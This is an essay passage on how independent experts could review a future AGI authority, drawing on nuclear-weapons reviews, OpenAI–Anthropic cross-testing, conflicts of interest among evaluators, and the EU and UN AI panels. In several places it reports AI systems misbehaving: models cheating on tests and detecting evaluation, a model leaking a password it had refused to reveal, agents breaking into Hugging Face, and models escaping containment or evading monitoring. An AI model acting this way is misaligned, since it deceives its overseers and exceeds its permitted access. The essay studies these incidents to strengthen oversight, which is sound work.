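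Members of JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence, can study classified questions without working for a weapons laboratory. In 1994 the group examined the plan for maintaining the nuclear stockpile without explosive tests, and in 2015 it examined the stockpile's future. In 2019 the NNSA was planning three more studies with JASON, including one on the ageing of plutonium, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA*.

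JASON has had to defend its independence from its sponsors. In 2002 the Pentagon research agency that oversaw the group tried to choose its new members, and JASON refused, Physics World reported. The dispute ended with the group answering to a more senior Pentagon official. In April 2019 a congressman revealed at a hearing that the Pentagon had ended JASON's contract (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). JASON soon received an offer of a replacement contract, but only for eight months. That December, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) reported that Congress had directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group.

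JASON could refuse to let its sponsor choose its members, but it needed help from elsewhere in government when the sponsor stopped paying. An AGI authority's security-cleared reviewers would be safer from such pressure if the legislature funded them for several years at a time and they chose their own successors. The group might then become insular, so a fixed share of places could go to people from other fields, such as the nuclear fuel expert who helped with plutonium.

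### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The closest equivalent among frontier labs came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, which were already on the market. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface, although both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

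OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether the models made up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more errors. In tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its users do not want, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it could not. In another test, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to steal a password and decided not to reveal it, but then printed the password while explaining its refusal.

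Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It rated o3 the most robust, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against drawing broad conclusions from its results. Its testers knew their own models better than Anthropic's, and in one test they replayed conversations that people had devised to trick particular OpenAI models. Claude might have scored well on that test only because it had different weaknesses. OpenAI also found that errors by its automatic grader had made Claude look worse than it was in one of the jailbreak tests.

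| Arrangement | Compulsory? | What reviewers may see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories' independent assessments | No, but authorised by law | All stockpile inspection and explosive test data | The director of the reviewed laboratory |
| Weapons laboratories' red teams | Yes | The laboratory's assessments and any independent ones | The director of the reviewed laboratory |
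| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | No | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | The public |

The AI companies were more open with the public than the weapons laboratories are, but less open with each other. Testing a finished model can show that it misbehaves but may not show why, because the cause may lie in training data and methods that the tester cannot see. Timing also limited the exercise, because OpenAI had launched a successor, GPT-5, before it published the results. OpenAI said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched its own research priorities, but it valued the less familiar scenarios Anthropic had tried, which is some evidence that a rival's tests add something.

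### Do commercial rivals have reason to be frank?

The two companies later came close to a more formal deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. In early 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site summarising The Information's reporting, said each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. They abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage.

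Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests several reasons why such deals might fail. A tester learns where its rival's model breaks, which is normally a trade secret. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. And if a company released a model despite a rival's written warning and the model then hurt someone, the warning could be ruinous in court. A company that refuses to take part has no such warning on file. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing will last only if the law requires every company to do it. Nobody has shown that any of these worries ended the talks, but they give lawyers many grounds to object.

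Companies have more reason to be frank about a rival's faults than about their own. Finding a serious flaw in a competitor's model might win customers, so a tester has an incentive to look hard. Regulators on IAEA missions, by contrast, may go easy on a host because their own turn is coming. A company testing a rival may also exaggerate, and the rival will suspect it of that. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been fair when they tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI reported tests in which Claude did better than OpenAI's models, and Anthropic gave its highest rating to an OpenAI model. But the models were already on sale, so neither company was deciding whether the other could release its next product.

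Rivals may also agree to keep quiet. If OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models shared a dangerous flaw, publishing it could bring stricter regulation on both companies. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could certify each other and make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market, without making anyone much safer. A government tester with the right to repeat some of the tests would make such arrangements riskier for the companies.

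In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the frontier lab xAI, proposed giving competitors a week or two to review each new model before its release. The government would act only if a company failed to fix a problem that a rival had reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats and vulnerabilities but not unreleased models. Musk's plan would catch some flaws in time to fix them, but two weeks is far less than the months that Livermore's teams spend each year on weapons that change slowly.

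In September OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption from competition law, although two senators had proposed a narrow one for sharing information about certain dangers, including loss of control over AI systems. Later that month, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the companies were planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Such a body could make cross-testing a condition of membership, as the nuclear operators' associations do with their reviews. This would work only if companies chose to join or the government required them to.

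### What a single AGI project would lose

An AGI authority might merge the frontier labs into one public project. Staff would then have no commercial reason to be guarded with each other. The merger would also end the race between the companies and leave fewer places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. But the authority would lose the independent teams whose different methods might expose its mistakes.

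Sandia gives some idea of how a laboratory manages without a rival. No other US institution matches its expertise in the non-nuclear parts of weapons, so it relies more on testing, which the moratorium allows for those parts. It also has an internal assessment team, drawn entirely from Sandia staff, that is separate from the projects it reviews and reports to the laboratory's director. Sandia's written rules call for outside reviewers, but in 2014 the Academies' panel found that experts from elsewhere only occasionally took part in reviews of components and subsystems. This sort of in-house review had missed the mathematical error that the British reviewer found.

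A merged AI project could test its models much more freely than anyone can test a warhead. Some of the most important questions would still be hard to test safely, such as whether a model would obey an order to shut down once it controlled something valuable and could resist. The project would depend on its staff's reasoning to answer these questions, as weapons designers do, so a second team that reasoned differently would be useful.

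The authority could keep two teams within its own organisation, each with its own code, training methods and tests, and a legal right to see all of the other's data. It would be cheaper to have only one team build models and the other examine them. The second team might catch many errors in testing, but its members would gradually lose the judgement that comes from building such systems, as the Academies feared would happen to weapons designers who never designed a weapon. Two full teams would cost more and give thieves more targets. The authority would also have to avoid making the teams compete in public over whose model to deploy, or it could repeat the quarrel over the Reliable Replacement Warhead.

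Even a good arrangement might not last. In 1996 and 1997, before the current process existed, two independent teams re-examined every part of the W76 warhead. The weapons complex then replaced such reviews with smaller ones it found less cumbersome. An AGI authority under pressure to move quickly would be tempted to do the same, so its founding law should require the second team and protect its budget.

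A second team would be much less useful against abuse of power. Both teams would work for the same leaders, who would decide what the models were for. If the leaders wanted a model that could help them spy on their opponents, the second team's job would be to check that it worked.

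## How AI experts' ties to frontier labs affect their judgement

Reviewers from outside an AGI authority would not work for its leaders, as a second team inside it would. But they would have to understand the authority's work, and many of the people who could do so have worked for a frontier lab, taken its grants or hoped for a job there. A sceptic could conclude that nobody is fit to review the authority:

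1. Reviewing an AGI authority takes frontier knowledge, which means knowing how labs build the most capable models and how those models behave.
2. Nearly everyone with frontier knowledge has ties to a frontier lab.
3. People with such ties cannot judge impartially.
4. Therefore no forum is both competent and impartial.

A tie is any link that gives a reviewer a stake in the organisation under review. If an authority regulates a lab, buys from it or hires its staff, its decisions affect everyone with a stake in that lab, so a tie to the lab is usually a tie to the authority too.

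Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because "nearly everyone" excludes some people and a panel needs only a dozen or so. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. If 95% of them had disqualifying ties, 2,100 would not. The sceptic must add that these 2,100 are unsuitable because the people who know most about frontier AI also have the closest ties to the labs. That may well be true, but the argument then depends on how much a reviewer needs to know.

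### What reviewers need to know

Some questions require frontier knowledge that outsiders cannot get from published work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies now make over 90% of notable AI models and increasingly withhold details such as training code and dataset size, and the most capable models are the least transparent.

Testing these models takes experience too. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. A reviewer who did not know this might accept a good result without question.

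Other questions about an AGI authority are more ordinary. A security engineer can check who can copy its models, an auditor can check whether it favours one supplier, and a lawyer can check whether it followed its own licensing rules. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want teams that evaluate AI to include people who can design experiments, interview staff and understand the places where people use a system. But they also cite a survey whose respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

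So the first premise is true of a panel as a whole but not of each member. At least one member has to know how a frontier model can deceive its testers. The others need to understand that person's explanation and be willing to question it.

### The access gap

Frontier knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so they have stronger models than outsiders have seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. By then a misaligned model could have tampered with its successor or set up copies of itself inside the company without permission. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites an incident that tests of a finished model could not have caught. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models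 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing.

Even government testers have limited access. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the public had no independent confirmation. Some testers told Axios that they now got days with a new model instead of weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers and subject to usage limits.

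The gap has narrowed a little. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than outside evaluators had previously had. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

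People outside the labs lack some frontier knowledge because companies withhold it, so the sceptic's second premise is less permanent than it looks. A capable engineer could learn much of that knowledge once she had access. A founding law could give reviewers a right to see whatever the authority's own staff can see. Reviewers would start out knowing less than insiders but could catch up during the review.

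### Who has ties, and of what kind

Pay is the most obvious tie. By 2019, 68% of the researchers Akcigit and colleagues tracked worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Newer figures cover only people starting their careers. Stanford HAI found that 63% of those who completed AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 went into industry and 32% into academia. The number of new doctorates rose 22% in two years, and all the growth went to academia. "Industry" includes companies that train no frontier models, so the share working at frontier labs must be smaller.

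Former employees of a frontier lab may stay loyal to it or keep friends there. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, a body that promotes outside audits of frontier labs, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. He probably learned in those jobs what an auditor should ask for.

Labs also do or pay for much of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) covers 75 system cards, the documents in which labs describe new models and how they tested them. Labs had carried out 68% of the 519 cited evaluations internally. The same few outside organisations appeared in different labs' cards, and some received money from labs whose models they helped to evaluate. The figures cover only the testing that labs chose to report, and they don't measure how many other people could do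 it.

A lab that funds a test can gain rights over it. The research group Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions in FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. OpenAI owns these questions and can see them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch holds back. These rights matter when comparing OpenAI's scores with a competitor's.

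There seems to be no public count of evaluators who own shares in the labs. Epoch AI discloses on its website that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, and says the gains support its mission. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former lab employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares.

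Many university researchers have received grants from industry. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) examined professors who had published at a leading language-processing conference in 2022 and had information about themselves online. Two-thirds had received industry funding at some point: 72% of those in the United States, 69% in China and 38% in Europe. According to *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research* (2022), *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) estimated that 58% of AI ethics specialists at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies at some point in their careers.

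Counting only the funding that each paper acknowledges gives a much lower figure. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) found that 10% of papers at ten top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged funding from large technology companies, while 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding. They treat their figures as a lower bound, since authors do not always name their funders. A professor who once took a Google grant also does not have to mention it in every later paper.

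*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with an industry author at five conferences had also fallen from its peak by 2024. But this may be because companies are publishing less of what they learn, which would leave outsiders worse off.

Evaluators who refuse the labs' money need other donors. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier labs, and its supporters include several large foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. But a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided more of the funding for the evaluations in the system cards than chance would explain. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that a single grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, has directed roughly 30 to 40% of the money for AI safety research. One of its co-founders joined Anthropic in 2025, though the newsletter found no evidence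 that he influenced its grants. Evaluators who rely on the same donor may not be independent of one another, even if they are independent of the labs.

METR still needs the labs' cooperation. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having given it free use of their models. Chan told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, testers "have to stay on their good side". A disclosure form that covers only money would not reveal this tie.

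The hope of a job is even harder to detect. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the best-paid 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, and the gap has grown fivefold since 2001. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, by Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, compares researchers who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within three years by two to six percentage points. A young professor good enough to sit on a panel is therefore likely to be someone the labs want to hire.

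### Is it nearly everyone?

The figures do not show that nearly all AI researchers have ties to frontier labs. In broad counts, usually about two-thirds work in industry or have taken its money, and "industry" often includes companies that are not frontier labs. Most of these figures predate the labs' recent growth, so the share could be higher now. They also leave out social ties. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with lab staff and often shares their networks and ideas.

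The sceptic's argument sounds convincing because "frontier knowledge" changes its meaning between the premises. It can mean the broad expertise needed to question an AGI authority, which many people without close ties to a lab have. It can also mean experience of training frontier models. Nearly everyone with that experience probably has a tie, because hardly anyone has gained it outside a frontier lab, but a panel needs only a few such members.

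According to an article in Fortune (2026), most expertise on frontier safety is inside the labs, but METR, Apollo, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of what independent verification requires. That seems right for specific tests, but none of them has reviewed a public body that builds AGI, so they would have to learn part of the job while doing it.

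### How ties affect what experts conclude

The third premise is too strong, but good evidence shows that money can bias experts. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies from a range of sciences in which research linked to industry tended to favour the results industry wanted. This can happen without fraud or pressure, because a company can fund scientists whose methods already tend to produce answers it likes and leave others to find money elsewhere.

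The remedy for bias depends on its cause. If money changes people's minds, a reviewer who gives it up may gradually become more impartial. If companies choose people who already agree with them, making those people sell their shares will change very little, so a panel needs members with other views.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied 295 articles on social media in leading journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half of the articles had at least one such author, although only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties. These were concentrated among prominent scientists, and authors with six or more of the papers almost always had ties. So if an AGI authority's legislature picked a panel by reputation, the panelists would probably have far more industry ties than the field as a whole.

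The study also found ties in places where a funder's influence is harder to see. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the papers disclosed this. Articles about users sharing misinformation had more industry ties than expected, while articles about how the platforms themselves work had fewer. This fits the worry that companies draw attention away from their products, but researchers who study users may need more data from the companies. The study did not test whether authors with ties reached different conclusions from authors without ties who asked the same question.

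Most researchers with industry ties probably do not think they are biased. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes academics who named a company as their funder and, in the same article, declared that they had no competing interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote an article urging evidence-based AI policy had not disclosed their ties to companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. These cases make voluntary declarations a poor safeguard, though they do not show that the researchers' arguments were wrong.

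Finance has clearer examples of how payment from a client can bias judgement. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it was supposed to audit, and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that studies of auditing have found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management. Kalkar and colleagues recount that, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. An analyst who rated securities honestly could therefore have lost the bank's business to a more lenient competitor.

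Ties do not always produce a favourable verdict. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI, which rates labs' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI still lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. It also ranked Anthropic first, which may be correct. Nobody can tell whether that ranking is biased without comparing it with one from an evaluator that uses the same criteria but has no such funder.

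The evidence therefore supports a weaker third premise, that people with ties to frontier labs are more likely to overlook or excuse some things, often without noticing. That is a good reason to limit how many of them sit on a panel, but it does not make their testimony worthless.

#### Harsh or lenient?

Most of this evidence concerns people judging a company that pays them, or its products. A panel reviewing an AGI authority would be judging a public body, and ties to a lab could bias its members for or against the authority.

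A reviewer who owns shares in a lab has a reason to call the authority overcautious if it has halted the lab's best model. She has a reason to praise the authority if it buys the lab's models, because she profits from the contract. A reviewer with shares in a competing lab has the opposite reason in each case. If the authority has hired most of the lab's engineers, a reviewer who used to work with them may go easy on her friends, or may resent the authority for breaking up the company they built.

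Appointing people from rival labs could balance some of these interests. This would work fairly well when a panel is judging whether the authority treated one company unfairly, but badly when it is judging whether the authority should let anyone train more powerful models, since every lab might gain from permission. A useful disclosure form would therefore cover what the reviewer stands to gain or lose from each possible finding.

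If the authority took over frontier development, experts' ties to it would matter more than their ties to the labs. The authority would be the main source of jobs, grants and access in the field, so even an academic with no connection to any company might be afraid to offend it.

### Why one outsider can help

Bias is only part of the problem, because experts without ties to frontier labs can still share a blind spot. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

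Suppose ten insiders look for a dangerous flaw in one of the authority's models. With probability 0.2, the flaw falls in a blind spot they all share, so none of them can see it. Otherwise, each insider misses it half the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5¹⁰), or about 20%. Almost all of that comes from the shared blind spot, because all ten would miss a flaw outside it only about 1 time in 1,000.

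Adding an outsider who is much worse at the job and misses the flaw 80% of the time still helps if her mistakes are independent of the insiders'. The panel then misses the flaw only if she and the insiders all miss it, so its chance of failure falls from 20% to about 16% (0.8 × 20%). Two more outsiders like her lower it to about 10%.

| Panel | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 insiders | 20.1% |
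| 20 insiders | 20.0% |
| 10 insiders and 1 outsider | 16.1% |
| 10 insiders and 3 outsiders | 10.3% |
| 7 insiders and 3 outsiders | 10.6% |
| 3 outsiders | 51.2% |

Adding ten more insiders to a panel of ten insiders barely changes the risk, while replacing three of the original ten with outsiders halves it. But a panel made up only of outsiders does badly because it misses too many flaws that an insider would have found. Sandia's British reviewer is a real example of what one outsider can add.

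The result depends on the outsiders being independent. If the insiders' blind spot extends to them half the time, perhaps because they learned about AI from the labs' publications, three outsiders cut the risk only to about 15%. Outsiders would also have less to catch if the insiders' blind spot covered far fewer than one flaw in five.

The example also depends on the panel acting when only one member sees a problem. In practice, ten insiders might tell the outsider that she has misunderstood, and often they would be right. The panel should therefore have to record and test her concern, and she should be able to publish a dissent if the others still disagree.

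### What would reduce the ties

#### Cooling-off periods

The simplest cooling-off rule would require reviewers to have left the labs at least, say, two years ago. Some loyalties would fade in that time, but their knowledge would also become dated, so the rule works best if reviewers have full access to current models. A long cooling-off period would probably lead to more exceptions for "unavoidable" conflicts.

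A ban on taking a job at a lab after the review would address reviewers' hopes of being hired as well as their existing loyalties. But at the very top of the field, where the pay gap is about $1.5 million a year, a two-year ban could cost a reviewer $3 million. A legislature could compensate reviewers or choose people near the end of their careers, who have less to gain from pleasing a future employer. The ban should also cover jobs at the authority.

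#### Selling shares

Requiring reviewers to sell their shares is relatively easy because they give up little and anyone can check that they have complied. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. For an AGI authority, the rule should cover every lab whose value its decisions could substantially change. People who cannot yet sell their shares could still give evidence as witnesses.

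Selling shares should be a minimum requirement, because it doesn't remove friendships, career hopes or a shared way of thinking. The EU requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for organisations working inside the labs to have no other significant business with them, receive no payment that depends on their findings and include people with differing viewpoints.

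#### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that labs pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimate would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate them so that no assessor depended on one company for long. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee, with a separate administrator to assign the work. They model part of their design on the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, which collects compulsory fees from those companies.

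A voluntary fund would be a weaker safeguard. Meta set up a $130 million trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove users' posts. The trust separates Meta from the board's members, but they still rely on Meta to add more money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and keeps its scientific reviewers separate from both.

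An AGI authority's reviewers would need a similar separation from the authority. The labs could pay a compulsory fee into the fund, but neither they nor the authority should decide who gets the work or whether the fund continues. The funding would also have to be long-term. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues, mainly from African cases, that project grants can pay for a good evaluation but not for the permanent staff and computing power needed to follow models as they change.

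Pooling would remove the reason to please a particular client. It would not widen the range of opinion if the fund always chose the same few organisations, so some of the money should go to new ones.

#### Foreign reviewers

Reviewers from other countries might have fewer ties to American labs. Among language-processing professors, those in Europe were about half as likely as those in the United States to have taken industry money. But 65% of the European students had received industry funding or done an industry internship, so the difference may shrink as they become professors.

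There are also few foreign organisations to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the main outside organisations assessing the safety of frontier AI were all in the United States and the United Kingdom. A government might not let foreigners see its most powerful models in any case, although the nuclear regulators' missions show that states sometimes accept visitors from rival countries. Foreigners might more easily review how the authority keeps records, handles complaints and controls access, because they would need to see fewer secrets.

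#### Experts from nearby fields

Panels could recruit people from computer security, statistics, nuclear safety and auditing who know how complex systems fail. Few of them depend on a frontier lab for their careers, and they are less likely to make the same mistakes as AI researchers. They would need some months of training and a few insiders to explain the models. Recruiting them would reduce shared blind spots more than any of the other remedies, and a legislature could start before the authority exists.

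Not every outsider would be useful, so the panel should test all its members, including insiders. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test examiners, on cases with known answers, and sometimes mixing the tests into routine work so that evaluators do not recognise them. For an AGI authority, an independent group could plant known flaws in a model and record who found them. If every insider missed the same flaw, the test would reveal a blind spot they share. The tests could not cover kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of.

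## Outside experts who already review frontier AI

After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three groups of outside experts took up the incident. METR published an investigation in August, a United Nations panel of scientists published a brief in September, and a panel that advises the European Union's AI regulator held a special meeting in October. EU law created the regulator's panel, UN member states set up the UN panel by resolution, and METR has access to frontier labs because the labs grant it.

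### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gave the office a scientific panel of up to 60 experts with two-year terms. The Commission appointed the full 60 on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

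*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from its panel of scientific advisers for a year, until its own investigative powers took effect in August 2026. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year.

#### Who may join

During their term, members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Unlike the National Academies, the Commission has no exception for conflicts it considers unavoidable, so an engineer who still works at a frontier lab cannot join even if the panel needs her expertise.

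The ban does not cover past jobs, and one member, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Nor does it expressly cover shares or a lab's grants to a member's university. Members must instead declare anything that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including the interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations with members' CVs, so anyone can examine the panel as Krimsky and Schwab examined the crops panel.

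The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had wanted a stricter standard. Its letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), warned that AI companies had spent years cultivating academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that conflicts of interest cannot be managed and must be eliminated. The letter added that if the panel is not visibly impartial, a company could persuade a court to overturn decisions that relied on the panel's advice, as had recently happened in a case about a medicine. By the ICCL's standard, Brundage probably should not be a member.

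The Commission also had to spread the seats across countries. Each EU member state should have at least one national on the panel and may have no more than three, and at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. According to the Commission's list, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, including two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one Chinese national. Most members work at universities. The country quotas may have kept out some stronger candidates, but they make it less likely that everyone on the panel trained in the same few places.

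#### From suspicion to alert

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to belong in the Act's "systemic risk" category. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert lets the Commission demand documents, test the model and request measures from the company. The Commission can also place the model in the systemic-risk category, which obliges the company to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

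Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote to send it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information before the two weeks start. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for this, although it must give reasons when it refuses a panel request for information. The panel's secretariat must publish members' opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and similar material, but the regulation doesn't mention publishing alerts. The public might therefore never hear of an alert that the office closed.

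The panel needs evidence to issue a good alert, but it cannot demand any from a company directly. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, first needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. She must then show the AI Office that she cannot do the task without the information and that she is asking for no more than she needs. The office weighs this against the company's trade secrets and may refuse. If it agrees, the Commission sends the request, and only the rapporteur and two colleagues may read the answer, for a limited time.

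If those three members found something alarming in a company's confidential documents, they would need 31 votes to issue an alert, at least 28 of them from members who had not read the documents. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it wastes much of the benefit of having 60 members with different backgrounds. If all three readers overlooked the same problem, no other member could catch it.

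The AI Office has a good deal of influence over the panel in other ways. Together with the Commission's research service, it provides the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission decides which members work on each task. It pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid.

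This is a reasonable way to run a body of advisers. The panel exists to help the AI Office supervise companies, and the office does not have to explain its own conduct to the panel. The arrangement would work badly for an AGI authority that was itself under review, because the authority could dismiss its reviewers' warnings and would decide what they could see. It would still be worth copying the rule that the AI Office must regularly tell a board of member states which requests for information it has received from the panel and what it decided, so the office cannot refuse them all without the states finding out.

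#### The panel's first months

In October 2026, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems had attacked outside organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. They discussed models escaping control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.

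The panel then helped write the AI Office's questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether anyone in the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That had been a topic at the October meeting, so the panel may well have suggested the question.

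The panel's members first met in person on 23 November. The Commission's account, published two days later, covers their work since October and mentions no qualified alert. The panel may not have needed one, since an alert is mainly a way to get the AI Office to investigate, and the office was already investigating. But nobody knows yet how the office would treat a warning it did not want.

The panel's 60 experts also depend on companies giving true answers, and even good questions will be of limited help if the AI Office cannot check the replies. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three advocacy groups complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check, for example, test results and how much computing power a company has used.

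### The United Nations' panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The secretary-general drew up a shortlist, and member states appointed 40 people from it. The chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also sits on the EU's panel. The panel is supposed to summarise existing research for governments every year and publish shorter briefs when something important happens. Its job does not include investigating companies.

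Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* how member states designed the panel. The developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running it, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. But the states could not settle on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write its rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

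The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, works very differently from the AI panel. All its member governments decide its procedures and approve the summary of each report line by line. A full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. In the report, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's growing capabilities.

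#### Who pays the members?

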